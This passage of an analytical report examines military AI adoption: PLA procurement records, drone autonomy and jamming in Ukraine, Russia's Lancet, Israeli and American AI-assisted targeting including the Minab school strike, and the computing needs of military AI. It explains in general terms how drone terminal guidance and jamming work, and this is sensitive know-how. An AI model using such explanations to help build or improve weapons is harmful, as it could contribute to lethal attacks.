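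| Firms reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

Firms reporting no state ownership won almost half of these contracts but only 26 percent of the money. State firms won about a quarter of the contracts and 63 percent of the money. The state conglomerate China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) won 90 contracts, while the most successful of the other firms, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won 20.

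Two thirds of the firms without declared state ownership started after 2010. They won 61 percent of their recorded bids, compared with 63 percent for state firms, although the notices list only the three most competitive bidders for each contract.

Almost half of the research contracts went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close military ties. Universities better known for civilian research also won contracts. Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University, which an Australian think tank had rated a low security risk, won five.

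The PLA has widened its pool of suppliers for small AI contracts, but state firms keep most of the large ones. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that military-civil fusion may not explain the wider pool, because China's civilian technology industry grew rapidly over the same years.

It is also hard to separate state firms from private ones. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded the drone company Sichuan Tengden in 2016, and two provincial-level governments invested in it. The researchers still count it as a firm without state ownership. The PLA Rocket Force bought the company's TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, in one of the first known sales of a complete military system to the PLA by a non-state company.

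The awards also provide a little evidence on whether China is in an arms race. The PLA published 1,039 AI awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 percent. Their value rose by 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. That increase is slightly above Wallace's threshold, though he applied it to whole military budgets, and far below the growth implied by the American request for 2027. Secret spending may have grown at a very different rate.

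### What Chinese experts doubt

Chinese specialists are often less confident about the PLA's progress than worried American officials. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Writers linked to the PLA produced 20 of these, and people in the defence industry another 16. Many hoped to overtake the United States, as Kania had also found in 2017, but most thought the Americans were ahead. One group at Tsinghua described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy", which Bresnick suspects is an exaggeration.

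Many of the writers did not trust the software. A commander cannot see why a neural network recommends a strike, and so might ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Some feared that autonomous weapons would hit civilians or friendly troops, or that a war would escalate. They also worried that an enemy could corrupt the training data without the PLA noticing.

Better testing could build trust, but the writers thought China's testing was inadequate. Trials are expensive and cannot cover every situation, and the PLA lacked common standards for them. A drone that passes tests individually can still fail in a swarm, so the PLA would also have to test the whole swarm.

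Networks were another weakness. Drones produce more video than military links can easily carry, and jamming cuts their connection to ground stations. A swarm needs even better communications because its drones constantly exchange data with each other. Some writers wanted more autonomous drones, which would depend less on these links, but greater autonomy makes the problem of trust worse.

The articles also describe a shortage of combat data, poor sharing between the services and military records that exist only on paper.

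Political control makes the PLA's progress with AI harder to assess. Criticising the PLA can damage a career in China, and censors can remove whole publications, so experts may be more worried than they admit in print. Nouwens lists political risk among the obstacles to using AI in command. One possible result is that a military that punishes bad news trains its software on reports that officers wrote to please their superiors.

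The doubts in these articles are fairly credible because the writers had little to gain professionally from embarrassing the PLA, although researchers who want funding have a reason to point out gaps. Bresnick notes that the American military has similar problems, so the articles do not show that China is behind. They also predate the spread of advanced Chinese chatbots, though better language models do not fix jammed radio links or missing test standards. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the Pentagon told Congress that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones in 2024.

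### Displays, exercises and service

At a military parade in September 2025, China showed uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, The Decoder reports. Spectators could see that the PLA had the machines but not whether their software worked, because drones carried on lorries don't need to run it.

In March 2026 state television showed a full demonstration of Atlas, a drone swarm system with separate vehicles for launch, command and support. CETC, which makes swarm software, later warned in an article that a spectacular swarm is not necessarily effective in combat. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarises the article, which describes swarms of identical drones as mature and able to regroup after losses or jamming. The swarms still had trouble recognising small targets in cluttered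 surroundings and working with other kinds of vehicle on land and at sea. CETC also complained of overlapping projects and hype. Because the company has an interest in praising swarms, its criticisms are more informative than its praise.

A Chinese team set a world record in 2026 with a swarm of 116 underwater drones, according to *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm* (Hively, 2026). The coordination was impressive, but no enemy was trying to disrupt the swarm during the record attempt.

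Exercises show equipment that is closer to service. In August 2026 the PLA released *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026), which shows soldiers training with robot dogs and small drones. In another clip from that week, *When Drones Swoop* (2026), army drones find and strike an uncrewed boat. The boat is the target, so the clip is evidence of drone training, not of uncrewed vessels in Chinese service. Infantry brigades are also experimenting with ways to survive enemy drones, but analysts warn that they are duplicating each other's efforts, according to The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026).

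The PLA's use of DeepSeek is harder to see. In a 2025 investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and purchasing records. It found signs of DeepSeek models in a dozen PLA tenders from that year, and one tender that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. In February 2025 the state arms company Norinco unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres per hour.

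Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said a DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the speed is of little use if the assessments are wrong. Reuters also could not establish whether all the products in the records existed, or whether anyone had fulfilled a 2024 tender for robot dogs that scout together and clear explosives.

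The TB-001 drone is a firmer example of a system in service, because the Rocket Force has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. But those flights do not show how much the drone does without a human operator. Public evidence on Maven includes figures on regular users and an assessment of how many staff it saved, but nothing comparable is public for any Chinese system.

### Does China adopt AI quickly or slowly?

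In *China's AI Arsenal* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argue that China is moving fast on military AI. They say the military is running many cheap experiments that could each bring a small improvement, and is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" (quoted in Hvylya). The government also offers civilian companies subsidies and tax breaks to adapt their products for military use.

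FPRI (2026), an American think tank, agrees with Scharre that the contest is mainly about adoption. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026) reports that China is studying the war in Ukraine more systematically than any other outside power, though there are limits to what it can learn from a war it is not fighting.

Comparing a six-month Chinese software contract with a major American weapons programme can make China look faster than it is. The Chinese records do not include major weapons, so a fairer comparison is with American office software such as GenAI.mil, which spread just as quickly.

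Those who think the PLA is slower point first to its purges. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China described widespread removals of generals and admirals (Erickson 2025, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*). Officers who fear an investigation may avoid approving anything risky, and in July 2026 Xi called for continued efforts against corruption and better supervision of major projects. But the removals began in 2023, and the PLA still awarded more public AI contracts in 2024, so the purges did not stop small purchases. They may even increase demand for AI, since leaders who doubt their commanders' loyalty could, Nouwens suggests, use command software to bypass them.

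Central control may be a more lasting problem, because software that gives a major good options in seconds saves little time if the major must then wait an hour for a general's permission. In an article for CEPA, Bresnick warns that the PLA's centralised decision-making may keep it from gaining much from decision-support software, and doubts that it has enough technically skilled staff.

The PLA's lack of war experience also makes it harder to know which tools would work. It can train troops and software in simulations, but these can include only the surprises their designers have thought of. According to Lee's *Overtaking on the Curve?*, most analysts in 2023 judged the PLA to be far from revolutionary uses of AI. Two years later, Nouwens still considered AI-enabled command a distant prospect.

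Both views could be right, because a military can start trials quickly and still be slow to put what it tests into routine use. Most of the evidence for speed is about starting projects, while the doubts are mainly about what happens afterwards.

Repeat orders would help to show whether the PLA's experiments are leading to adoption. If the trials are succeeding, the PLA should begin to order the same product in quantity for many units, along with spare parts, repairs and training. The experiments are not leading to adoption if different units keep requesting similar prototypes year after year, and the complaints about duplication are weak evidence that this is happening. CSET's researchers could look for either pattern in the purchasing records, as long as the PLA keeps publishing them.

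Exercises would be more informative if the same equipment appeared every year in ordinary brigades, and if the PLA reported how its drone swarms performed against an opponent free to jam them. Some reports of failure would be a good sign for the PLA, because a military whose drones never fail in training is probably not testing them hard enough.

For command software, the best sign of routine use would be junior officers acting on its recommendations without waiting for approval, or staff savings like those measured for Maven. A unit that keeps using an AI system after a purge removes the general who championed it would also suggest that the system has become routine.

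## What have the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East shown about adoption?

War has made AI routine in cheap drone guidance and in software that helps staff choose targets. But human pilots still fly most of the drones, and many published success rates come from people who use or sell the weapons.

### Why jamming creates demand for autonomy

Most attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. The pilot's commands travel by radio, and a jammer drowns them out with noise on the same frequency. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a jammer near the target becomes more effective as the drone approaches. If the pilot and a jammer beside a tank are 10 kilometres apart and transmit at equal power, the drone receives both signals at the same strength halfway between them. At 500 metres from the tank, the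 noise is 361 times stronger than the commands. The drone also descends at the end of its flight, and hills and trees can then block the pilot's signal even without a jammer.

Terminal guidance steers the drone over this final stretch. While the link still works, the pilot marks the target on the screen. A small computer on the drone stores that patch of the picture and searches each new video frame for the closest match. If the match has drifted to the left, the computer steers left, and it repeats this many times a second until impact. The simplest version works without identifying the object. It can lose a target that drives behind a tree, or switch to a similar object nearby. More advanced modules add a trained recognition model that can classify the target and find it again.

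Missiles have used terminal guidance for decades, but Steckler points out that its scale and price have changed. The Fourth Law's module costs about $300. He cites a March 2025 CSIS report which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. A $700 drone that gets through 15 percent of the time costs about $4,700 per arrival. With the module, the drone costs $1,000, and at 75 percent each arrival costs about $1,300. The module would pay for itself even if it raised arrivals only to 22 percent. However, not every drone that reaches its target hits it, and the precision of these strikes remained low.

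Armies want drones that jamming can't stop, and many have chosen fibre-optic cable, a low-tech competitor to AI. A fibre-optic drone unspools a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam. The cable adds weight and can snag, but the pilot sees a clear picture until impact. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic models now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. A fibre-optic drone from the Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner, Skycutter, also won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, with 99.3 points out of 100.

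### How Ukraine gets AI to the front

Brave1 is a Ukrainian government programme that connects technology developers with the armed forces. The defence analyst Branko Ruzic says it moves civilian technology, such as image-recognition software, into combat within weeks. His article *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026), in the US Army War College's journal, gives other reasons for Ukraine's speed. Fundraisers such as United24 and Come Back Alive pay for urgent equipment within days, without waiting for a state contract. Developers work close to the units that use their software and update it under fire, so a pilot who finds a fault can tell the person who will fix it.

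Foreign companies use the same route. The Bumblebee is an attack drone with terminal guidance, funded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Ukrainian forces were using it by early 2025. It had completed more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring and has flown thousands more since. Russian engineers who examined captured Bumblebees described the components as of "the highest quality". Their assessment is more convincing than a manufacturer's praise, but neither it nor the flight count shows how often the drone hits its target.

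Ukraine also uses AI away from the front line. Its Avengers software scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). A Ukrainian deputy defence minister gave that figure in 2024, and it may include the same vehicle several times. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, has worked with Ukraine since 2022 and helps its commanders combine satellite, drone and other intelligence.

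There is no reliable public count of how many Ukrainian drones use AI. In September 2026 the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that drones accounted for 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), but that figure includes drones with no AI. Steckler reports that many FPV drones now have some AI, but that drones flown entirely by pilots still vastly outnumber semi-autonomous ones. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which suggests that software could not replace them.

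Drones have more trouble finding targets on their own than following targets a pilot has already marked. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, says automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged (Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). The head of The Fourth Law also called the state of drone swarming "overstated" in January 2026. Both men's companies would profit from more confidence in autonomy, so their caution is credible.

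Even Ukraine was slow to adopt some technologies. Its senior leaders at first resisted FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, partly because both looked primitive. Russia gained an early advantage before demand from frontline troops changed the Ukrainian leaders' minds.

### Russia's Lancet

The Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that can circle over an area before diving into a target and exploding. A reconnaissance drone usually finds the target and sends its coordinates, and the Lancet then flies there. Its Russian manufacturer, ZALA, has fitted some Lancets with Jetson modules, small computers that the American company Nvidia designs for robots and other machines. The module runs image-recognition software during the final approach. Western sanctions forbid selling the modules to Russia, so smugglers supply them.

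Ruzic reports that open-source trackers had documented about 2,800 Russian Lancet drone strikes by mid-2024. At $30,000 to $35,000 each, those Lancets would have cost $84 million to $98 million, about the price of three American Reaper drones. Many of their targets, such as air-defence launchers and self-propelled guns, cost millions of dollars each. Engineers at ZALA, which makes the Lancet, respond to operators' complaints within weeks. Lancets examined up to early 2026 had better antennas, stronger warheads and clearer video than earlier ones.

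Russia claimed that 77.7 percent of its Lancet drones hit their targets. But the public record of strikes relies heavily on video that Russia chooses to release, and an army has more reason to publish hits than misses. For example, if only half of 1,000 Lancets hit, and Russia released video of 90 percent of the hits and 25 percent of the misses, viewers would see 450 hits and 125 misses, an apparent hit rate of 78 percent.

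Even an accurate hit rate would show little about AI, because the tally combines strikes in which software tracked the target with those in which an operator steered the Lancet all the way. A hit can also leave a vehicle repairable, and some targets were probably decoys, which both armies build from plywood or inflatable material.

### Does scarcity make militaries adopt faster?

Ruzic uses the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, to argue that scarcity makes armies more lethal. Sanctions cut Russia off from advanced factories and components, so it had to accept technical risk, test its weapons in combat and build what it could produce cheaply. Western armies had enough money to pursue accuracy, reliability and full documentation, and ended up with a few excellent machines that took five to ten years to develop. He concludes that the United States will lose future wars because it adapts too slowly,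 even if its algorithms are better.

He therefore wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by "cost-per-effect", the cost of a programme divided by its confirmed results in battle. In his example, a $30 million Reaper that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 munition that destroys one costs a tenth as much. The calculation leaves out missed shots, the Reaper's missiles and the reconnaissance drone that finds the munition's target. But Lancets, at $35,000 each, would have to miss about 88 percent of the time to cost as much per target as his Reaper. The more serious problem is that he made up the Reaper's 100 targets for illustration, and a Reaper that destroyed 1,000 would cost the same per target as the munition.

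The evidence that scarcity drove adoption is weaker than the evidence for cheap weapons. Russia was already under Western sanctions when ZALA unveiled the Lancet in 2019, yet by Ruzic's own account development accelerated only after the full-scale war began in 2022. Sanctions also tightened that year, so the Lancet alone can't show whether the war or scarcity was the cause. Ukraine helps separate the two, because it had Western money and could buy Western chips legally, yet Ruzic considers it the fastest adapter of all. It was short of soldiers and shells, but it was also fighting for survival, which could also explain its speed.

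The Lancet is also a success selected from the weapons Russia developed under sanctions. Russia first paraded another of them, the T-14 tank, in 2015 but then failed to mass-produce it. Ruzic concedes that scarcity can degrade an army by denying it essential technology or talent, and that interrupted supplies of Western parts have disrupted Lancet production. He distinguishes such shortages from "operational constraints", which force an army to choose speed and low cost. However, it is hard to know in advance which kind of constraint an army faces, and the theory cannot be proved wrong if constraints count as operational only when they produce good weapons.

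Iran's experience supports Ruzic's argument better. Iran designed the cheap Shahed attack drone under sanctions, before its own war with the United States, which suggests that scarcity pushes countries towards inexpensive designs. American forces quickly fielded SpektreWorks's copy, which shows that a rich country can also adopt a cheap weapon quickly when it wants one. The evidence fits a narrower version of Ruzic's argument, in which scarcity makes weapons cheaper and the pressure of war speeds up adoption.

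### Israeli targeting in Gaza

In Gaza, Israel used AI mainly to produce targets. Its Gospel system recommends buildings and other sites to strike. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the software produced 100 a day. Israel said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or nearly 430 a day. In the 2014 war it struck between 5,000 and 6,000 in 51 days, or at most about 120 a day. Part of that increase came from a decision to bomb far more heavily, not from the software.

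A second system, Lavender, rated people by how likely they were to be militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *'Lavender'* (2024), an article in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that a sample check had found it wrong about 10 percent of the time, which would mean about 3,700 people marked by mistake. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly confirming that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could approve the entire list in about five working weeks.

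The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently. In both accounts, people approved the strikes, but the accounts differ on whether those people did any real checking. The error rate remains an allegation because the officers were anonymous and outsiders cannot inspect the system, though the allegation is detailed and comes from several people who said they had used the system.

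Commanders also made decisions that no algorithm required. The officers said that, early in the war, the army permitted the deaths of 15 to 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant. Under that rule, many civilians would still have died even if the list of names had been perfectly accurate.

### American targeting in Iran

The American air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said that the Maven Smart System identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons to hit them (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Maven can cut planning from hours or days to minutes, and the military was plainly using it routinely to plan strikes. But Steckler writes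 that the US struggled to achieve favourable strategic results with the bombing, and he compares the campaign's count of more than 13,000 targets to the tallies of bombs dropped on Vietnam.

The deadliest known error came on the first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children. American planners believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The school had been there since at least 2016, but an American intelligence database still listed the building as military.

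Several people or systems could have caught the mistake before the Minab school strike. Years earlier, an analyst had noticed changes at the site and written a note, but it was in a system that wasn't connected to the one the planners used. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones. The targeting platform also displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings for "expediency".

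Accounts of AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was more likely to be the cause than new technology. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigators had found an overreliance on AI, alongside outdated intelligence and staffing cuts (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Investigators submitted their findings to the US command for the Middle East in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

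Old records can mislead people even when no AI is involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers relied on outdated maps. Maven increases the number of records that planners can turn into targets in a day. If one record in 200 is badly out of date, a list of 10 targets will probably contain no such error, while a list of 1,000 will contain about five. Human approval prevents strikes based on these errors only if someone has the time and information to find them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that humans had approved the strikes, but everything that went wrong at Minab could have happened even with their approval.

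The record of what the building was used for was wrong, so better image recognition would not have saved the school either. Recognition is also often wrong. Livingstone cites Pentagon data, reported in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad conditions, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Since the strike, Cooper's command has tightened its procedures and started using more AI to verify intelligence (The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026)). Software could help by comparing old and new satellite images of every target, provided that planners stop when it raises a warning.

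### Do these wars speed up racing among great powers?

Kempkey and colleagues consider it close to certain that wars such as Ukraine's speed up the development and spread of military AI. Russia, Iran, North Korea and China already exchange weapons, parts and lessons. Russia uses Iranian Shahed designs in combat in Ukraine, and what the two countries learn there improves the drones that Iran gives to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory.

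The second step, from faster development to a war between great powers, is much less certain. Kempkey and colleagues model the risk of such a war by multiplying the rate of crises between great powers, the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and an "instability effect" from smaller wars. An effect of 1 means that smaller wars make no difference. For example, if great powers had a serious crisis once every ten years and one crisis in 50 led to war, the yearly risk would be 0.2 percent with an effect of 1 and 0.3 percent with an effect of 1.5. They do not estimate the effect's size. They think it is probably above 1, but call the resulting increase in risk "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest".

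One reason for doubt is that the war in Ukraine may have shown that defence has the advantage. Drones and constant surveillance have caused very heavy losses in massed armoured attacks, and a government that expects an invasion to fail has less reason to start one. Much of the new spending on autonomous systems may also have little to do with any particular war.

The distinction between a reciprocal race and parallel modernisation matters most for the arms race debate. Chinese and American officers are both watching Ukraine and want more drones as a result. In Richardson's equations, this raises *g* and *h*, the pressures that exist whatever the rival does, but not the reaction terms *k* and *l*. Spending would rise in both countries at once and look like an arms race, but it would eventually level off unless each also reacted strongly to the other's purchases. The war could still start a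 real race if each government treated the other's new drones as a threat. Kempkey and colleagues think racing is likely to intensify, but the spread of battlefield technology is better evidence that states are copying what they see in the war than that they are reacting to each other.

### Do the lessons survive in peacetime?

Ruzic doubts that other countries can reproduce Ukraine's system, because the threat to national survival makes people accept the risks. He thinks they can borrow parts of it, such as putting engineers in military units and paying contractors for results in combat. Some countries are trying to do so. In July 2025 Ukraine began inviting foreign companies to test their products at the front, and a British defence minister has called for cutting procurement times from six years to two. Ruzic also wants to make Replicator's fast timetable permanent, which is an odd choice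 because the programme missed its target by a wide margin.

Some of what works in Ukraine may not work elsewhere. The Taiwan Strait is at least 130 kilometres wide, too wide for the small FPV drones that dominate the front in Ukraine to cross, and a recognition model trained on trucks in Ukrainian fields would need new data to find ships at sea. Terminal guidance should transfer more easily, because any radio-controlled weapon can lose its link.

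An army can also forget what it learned in its own war. In 2006 an American task force in Iraq, ODIN, began pairing Apache helicopters with drones. The brigade's commander told Steckler that up to 95 percent of missions succeeded with the pairing, compared with 80 percent without it. The task force kept experimenting and updating its equipment, but the Army did not build on that approach. When it began trying out Apaches with Shadow drones in 2014, it saw the pairing only as a temporary replacement for the scout helicopters it was retiring.

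## How much computing power do military uses of AI need?

Some military uses of AI run on a computing module that draws no more than 25 watts, while others need a data centre that draws about a million times as much. A shortage of advanced chips would stop some of these uses and barely affect others.

### Four uses and their chips

Since October 2023, American export rules have rated AI chips by "total processing performance", which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for sale to China. Nvidia's H100, a leading data-centre chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Other rules restrict some slower chips and some buyers.

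A drone's recognition model can run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, which belongs to the same family as the modules that smugglers supply for Russia's Lancet drones. It has 8 gigabytes of memory and draws 7 to 25 watts. A small recognition model needs about 29 billion operations to process one video frame, or roughly 860 billion a second at 30 frames a second. The module can perform more than 30 trillion a second, far more than the model needs, yet it scores below 300 on the performance measure used in US export controls on AI chips. Separate sanctions still forbid selling it to Russia.

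A command post can lose its link to the outside world for days, so it may want a language model that works offline. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits costs some quality but shrinks the model to 35 gigabytes. It then fits on an RTX A6000, a 300-watt workstation card from 2020 with 48 gigabytes of memory. The card has to read the whole model from memory to produce each token, or piece of a word, so it can produce about 22 tokens a second, which is fast enough for one officer. The card scores about 2,500 on the performance measure used in US export rules, which exempt cards of that speed if their makers don't design or sell them for data centres.

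A headquarters running many AI agents needs a data centre. An agent reads files, calls other programs, checks the results and tries again, so it can use far more tokens than a conversation does. Such a centre typically uses Nvidia H100s or newer chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and draws 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling. The headquarters could use older chips, but they would need more power for the same speed. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, scores 2,000 on the measure of processing performance used in US export controls. Eight V100s match the peak speed of one H100, but the chips alone draw 2,400 watts.

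Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes the most computing power. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations and up to 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, a leading open model of 2024. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips would take about 67 days and draw about 23 megawatts. Newer frontier models take much more computing power. The chips have to exchange results constantly, which makes it hard to replace them with slower ones spread across several sites.

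| Use | Typical hardware | Memory | Power | Above the 4,800 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition on a drone | One Jetson Orin Nano | 8 GB | 7–25 watts | No |
| Offline language model in a command post | One RTX A6000 | 48 GB | 300 watts | No |
| Agents for a large headquarters | Hundreds or thousands of H100s or newer chips | 80 GB or more per chip | Hundreds of kilowatts to several megawatts | Yes, unless it uses many older chips |
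| Training a frontier model | 16,384 H100s in 2024, more since | 1.3 million GB in total | 23 megawatts or more | Yes |

### A million users

An office assistant used by a million people would need only about 40 top chips running around the clock. This estimate assumes a 70-billion-parameter model and 10,000 tokens per person per day, or about 7,500 words read and written. For each token, the chip performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 1.4 × 10^11 operations in total. The estimate also assumes that each chip peaks at 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and averages 40 percent of that.

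10^6 users × 10^4 tokens × 1.4 × 10^11 operations = 1.4 × 10^21 operations a day

1.4 × 10^21 ÷ 86,400 seconds = 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second

1.6 × 10^16 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = about 40 chips

Forty chips fit in five servers, but if the same people switched to agents that use a thousand times more tokens, they would need about 40,000 chips and 57 megawatts of power.

Both figures are close to a minimum, because the example spreads the work evenly over 24 hours and keeps the chips busy. When a model writes an answer one token at a time, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and its speed can fall to 10 percent of peak. Demand is also uneven, because people tend to work at the same hours. If they do all their work in eight hours, and the busiest moment is twice as busy as the average over those hours, the system has to handle six times the 24-hour average load.

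| Conditions | Chips for chat | Chips for agents |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent of peak speed, even load | 40 | 40,000 |
| 10 percent of peak speed, even load | 160 | 160,000 |
| 40 percent of peak speed, busiest moment six times the average | 240 | 240,000 |
| 10 percent of peak speed, busiest moment six times the average | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last figure for agents is probably too high, since many agents can work overnight. The figures also depend on the model's design. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Using it would roughly halve the operations in the example, although the chips would still have to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory. A larger model that used all its parameters would raise the figures.

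Actual use of GenAI.mil has been much lighter than in the example. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes Emil Michael as saying the site had 1.5 million daily users in June. If each used 10,000 tokens a day, they would need about 60 chips. But even at a generous 2,000 tokens a prompt, about three chips running at 40 percent of peak speed could have handled the 57 million prompts the site had recorded by May.

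The Pentagon's AI agents have also needed few chips so far. An official told Breaking Defense (2026) that staff had run 1.1 million agent sessions by mid-April, when they were running about 180,000 a week. A session is one person using one agent once, so the 103,000 agents they had built averaged about 11 uses each. If every session used a million tokens, about 100 chips could handle the weekly load. The number of sessions would have to grow nearly 400-fold to need the 40,000 chips in the earlier example. That could happen fairly quickly if agents start each other without a person asking, and the Department of War counted hundreds of thousands of agents within six months of the site's launch. But in the spring of 2026, the Pentagon had enough chips for office AI.

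### The request for $46.0 billion

The Pentagon nevertheless asked for $46.0 billion, about 3 percent of its 2027 request, for "sovereign AI infrastructure". In its budget overview, the Department of War complains that its present "fragmented, disconnected" clusters of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, are inefficient and "fiscally unsustainable" because offices buy them ad hoc. The money is meant to pay for:

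- a shared backbone of AI infrastructure, most of it owned by the government
- some computing capacity that contractors would own and operate
- regional computing centres in the United States and abroad, some of them next to the military's regional commands
- a "strategic training core"
- computers in containers for units in the field

The complaint about scattered clusters makes economic sense. Suppose ten commands each need 10 chips on an average day and 60 in a crisis. They need 600 chips in all if each buys its own, but only 250 if they share and no more than three have a crisis at once. Sharing saves no chips in a war that puts all ten in crisis at once, and a few large centres are easier for an enemy to find and attack than many small ones.

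DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes the AI Arsenal initiative, a $29.5 billion plan to build hardened data centres for secret work at several sites and fill them with the newest chips. MeriTalk reports that the procurement budget includes a further $4.2 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure. That budget line had no money in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. Both sums are probably part of the $46.0 billion, which would leave about $12.3 billion for everything else, but the published descriptions don't make clear how they fit together.

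If a top chip costs roughly $50,000 once installed, including its share of the building and power supply, $46.0 billion would buy about 920,000 chips. That is 23 times the number in the agent example, and running them would take about 1.3 gigawatts. The department would not spend everything on chips at once, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the request as a multi-year investment. Still, chatbots would not need this many chips, so the request makes sense only if the Pentagon expects very heavy use of agents and simulation, or wants to train large models itself. The "training core" suggests that it wants at least the option to train them. A tenth of those chips could repeat Meta's 2024 training run in about 12 days.

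Congress seemed unlikely to provide the money in the form the Pentagon wanted. All of it depends on the stalled $350 billion bill, which Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November was "not going to happen". Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quotes him and reports that the Senate's alternative moves nearly $69 billion of the request into the ordinary budget and prioritises missile defence, drones and munitions.

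### Data centres on Army land

The Army is getting data centres without waiting for Congress by leasing unused land on its bases for 50 years to investors, who pay to build and run the centres. The investment firm Carlyle is to build one at Fort Bliss in Texas, and CyrusOne, a data-centre operator backed by the investment firm KKR, another at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026). In return, the Army gets a dedicated share of each centre's computing power for its weapons and decision-making software (The Washington Times, 2026).

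The Army expects the Fort Bliss centre to begin operating in fiscal 2027 and the Dugway centre in fiscal 2029 (U.S. Army, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*). An Army official told reporters that Fort Bliss would start with about 100 megawatts of computing and need 3 gigawatts of electricity by 2029 (The Texas Tribune, 2026). A hundred megawatts would run at least 70,000 H100 chips, more than the agent example needs, but most of those chips might serve other customers. If the Army's share were a tenth, it would have about 7,000.

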